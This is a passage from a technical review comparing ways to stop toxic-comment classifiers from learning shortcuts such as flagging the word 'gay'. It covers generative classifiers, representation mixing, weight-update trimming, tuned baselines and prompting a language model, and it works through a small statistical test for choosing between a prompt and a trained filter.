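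log P(text | label) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words, label)

To classify a new comment, the model calculates this sum once with the marker for "toxic" and once with the marker for "not toxic".

An ordinary classifier tends to learn little more once a shortcut makes it confident about most examples. A generative classifier still has to predict all the words that aren't part of the shortcut. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found that the learning signal from examples where the shortcut gives the right label soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but remained strong throughout training in the generative one.

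The generative classifier's accuracy in the worst group was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for standard training, but its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6%. A website that switched to it would make roughly twice as many errors in total.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They rewrote film reviews so that positive ones usually used young people's slang and negative ones usually sounded like Shakespeare. When style matched the label in 90% of the training reviews, BERT scored about 27% in the worst group and a generative GPT-2 scored nearly zero. On CivilComments, the pretrained version of BERT scored 44.8% and that of GPT-2 scored 32.8%.

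The two studies also had different results with a hybrid that places the label after the text, so that the model learns to predict the words and then the label. Li and colleagues found no benefit on CivilComments (35.4% in the worst group, compared with 35.7% without word prediction). Kasa and colleagues trained a hybrid of this kind from scratch, and it reached 54.0%, the best result in their comparison.

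Part of the dispute may come from how readily the models call a comment toxic. The smallest generative model in the study by Kasa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an overall accuracy of 88.6%. A program that labels every comment harmless would get the same scores without using any shortcut. Kasa and colleagues selected models by a score that depends mostly on the more common label, while Li and colleagues gave both labels equal weight. The film review results are harder to explain this way, but they came from a single random seed.

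Two studies compared generative and ordinary classifiers on simulated data, but neither settles what happens with a few hundred real comments. Li and colleagues found that a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples, whereas an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. The generative classifier did worse when they made the core feature noisier, which suggests it would also have trouble if an operator's comments were often ambiguous. Kasa and colleagues compared a small generative network with an ordinary one of nearly equal size on similar data, and the ordinary network did better in the worst group at every training-set size they tried.

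### Mixing examples and trimming updates

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the model's internal representations during training. A small helper model first divides the training data into examples it gets right, which presumably fit the shortcut, and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on an example from the first set, the method mixes in the representation of a random example from the second set with the same label:

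mixed = (1 − λ) · representation of the first + λ · representation of the second

λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. In the website's data, the representation of a harmless comment about football might be mixed with that of "I am a gay man", so the model would train on many harmless comments containing traces of "gay".

On CivilComments, this method raised accuracy on conflicting examples from 63.5% to 73.9%, while average accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 84.7%. Group DRO reached 69.5% on the same conflicting examples. On a collection of tweets, the method raised accuracy on conflicting examples from 35.6% to 61.2%. It needs no group labels, but it still depends on having enough varied exceptions. If only two harmless comments mention gay people, repeatedly mixing them into the others doesn't create new ways of mentioning gay people, and the model might only learn to recognise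 those two.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) describes a method applied after fine-tuning. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, breaks the difference in each weight matrix into patterns of change ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. Sun and Troitskii tested it on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four text datasets. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the patterns reduced the accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting examples by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but 68% corresponds to about three times.

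This assumes that the shortcut is among the weaker patterns, whereas GRASP, the method for removing a malicious persona, assumes that the unwanted pattern is the strongest and blocks it. Both assumptions can be true, because the persona was present in every training example and a typical shortcut has exceptions. An operator usually doesn't know which case applies. Sun and Troitskii say their method needs no labels, but they found the best number of patterns by measuring the gap, which requires group labels. The benefit also did not appear with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that many small developers use because it needs fewer computing resources.

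### Do these methods beat careful standard training?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for making image classifiers work in new settings and found that standard training, if carefully tuned, did about as well as the specialised methods. Their finding is an objection to this whole line of research.

Published results for standard training on CivilComments vary enough to make the objection plausible. Li and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, Kirichenko and colleagues 55.6%, Liu and colleagues 57.4%, and Bayat and colleagues 69.5%. This 16-point range is wider than the gains reported for JTT, group DRO or DFR. The studies used different models and settings, so a method's score means little without a baseline from the same study.

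Later comparisons on text partly support the objection. Li and colleagues chose all settings without group labels and trained all models from scratch. JTT then gained 2.3 points over standard training on CivilComments, compared with the 11.9 that Liu and colleagues had reported. Equalising the labels gained 4.8 points, and another two-stage method lost 3.9.

Korakakis and colleagues tested four methods on datasets from sources not seen in training. Standard training averaged 69.3%, and three established methods reached between 69.4% and 69.9%. Their own mixing method reached 72.4%, though researchers tend to know best how to tune a method they propose. On tests designed around known shortcuts, the established methods improved models trained on MNLI by roughly 7 to 10 points. These methods seem to help mainly against the shortcuts that such tests target, and much less with text that differs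 in other ways.

On images, better data can make a special training method unnecessary. Fazla and Hashemi used two helper networks to choose 10% of the Waterbirds training pictures, or about 480, and then trained in the standard way. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO on the full set. The website has a similar number of comments (400), but the researchers chose their pictures from nearly 4,800, and the website has no larger set to choose from.

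### A written definition instead of training

The remaining option is to give a large language model a written definition of abuse and ask it to judge each comment. The model isn't trained on the website's data, so it cannot learn a shortcut from it. In an extreme case, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training set and to no positive one. On a test where the marker no longer reliably indicated a negative review, the fine-tuned model scored about 51%, while the same model before fine-tuning scored about 87%.

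Results on hate speech suggest the same. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT models on tens of thousands of tweets, but the models scored only about 56% and 57% on HateCheck when hateful and harmless texts count equally. In 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models with written instructions, and all four scored above 95% on another set of templates. Because the tests and model generations differ, these results don't directly compare prompting with training. They also don't show how a current model would perform after careful fine-tuning on a few hundred comments.

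Prompting also doesn't fix the faults a model already has, such as missing hatred of women, which Wang and Song found, and misjudging reclaimed slurs, which Chance and Chang found. A written definition can state that reclaimed slurs are allowed, but the operator still has to test whether the model follows it.

If the operator uses a prompt, all 400 labelled comments can be used for testing. If accuracy on them is 80%, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on comments in general is about 4 percentage points either way. Only two of the 400 are harmless comments containing "gay", so the operator should label more of those before trusting either approach.

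The same comments can then decide between a prompt and a trained filter, as long as neither the prompt's author nor the filter has used them. Suppose the operator collects 80 harmless comments with "gay" and runs both systems on them. Comments that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If only the prompted model is right on 12 comments and only the filter on 3, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good systems is

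2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

That would be fairly good evidence that the prompt works on this kind of comment. The operator would also need a similar test on toxic comments.
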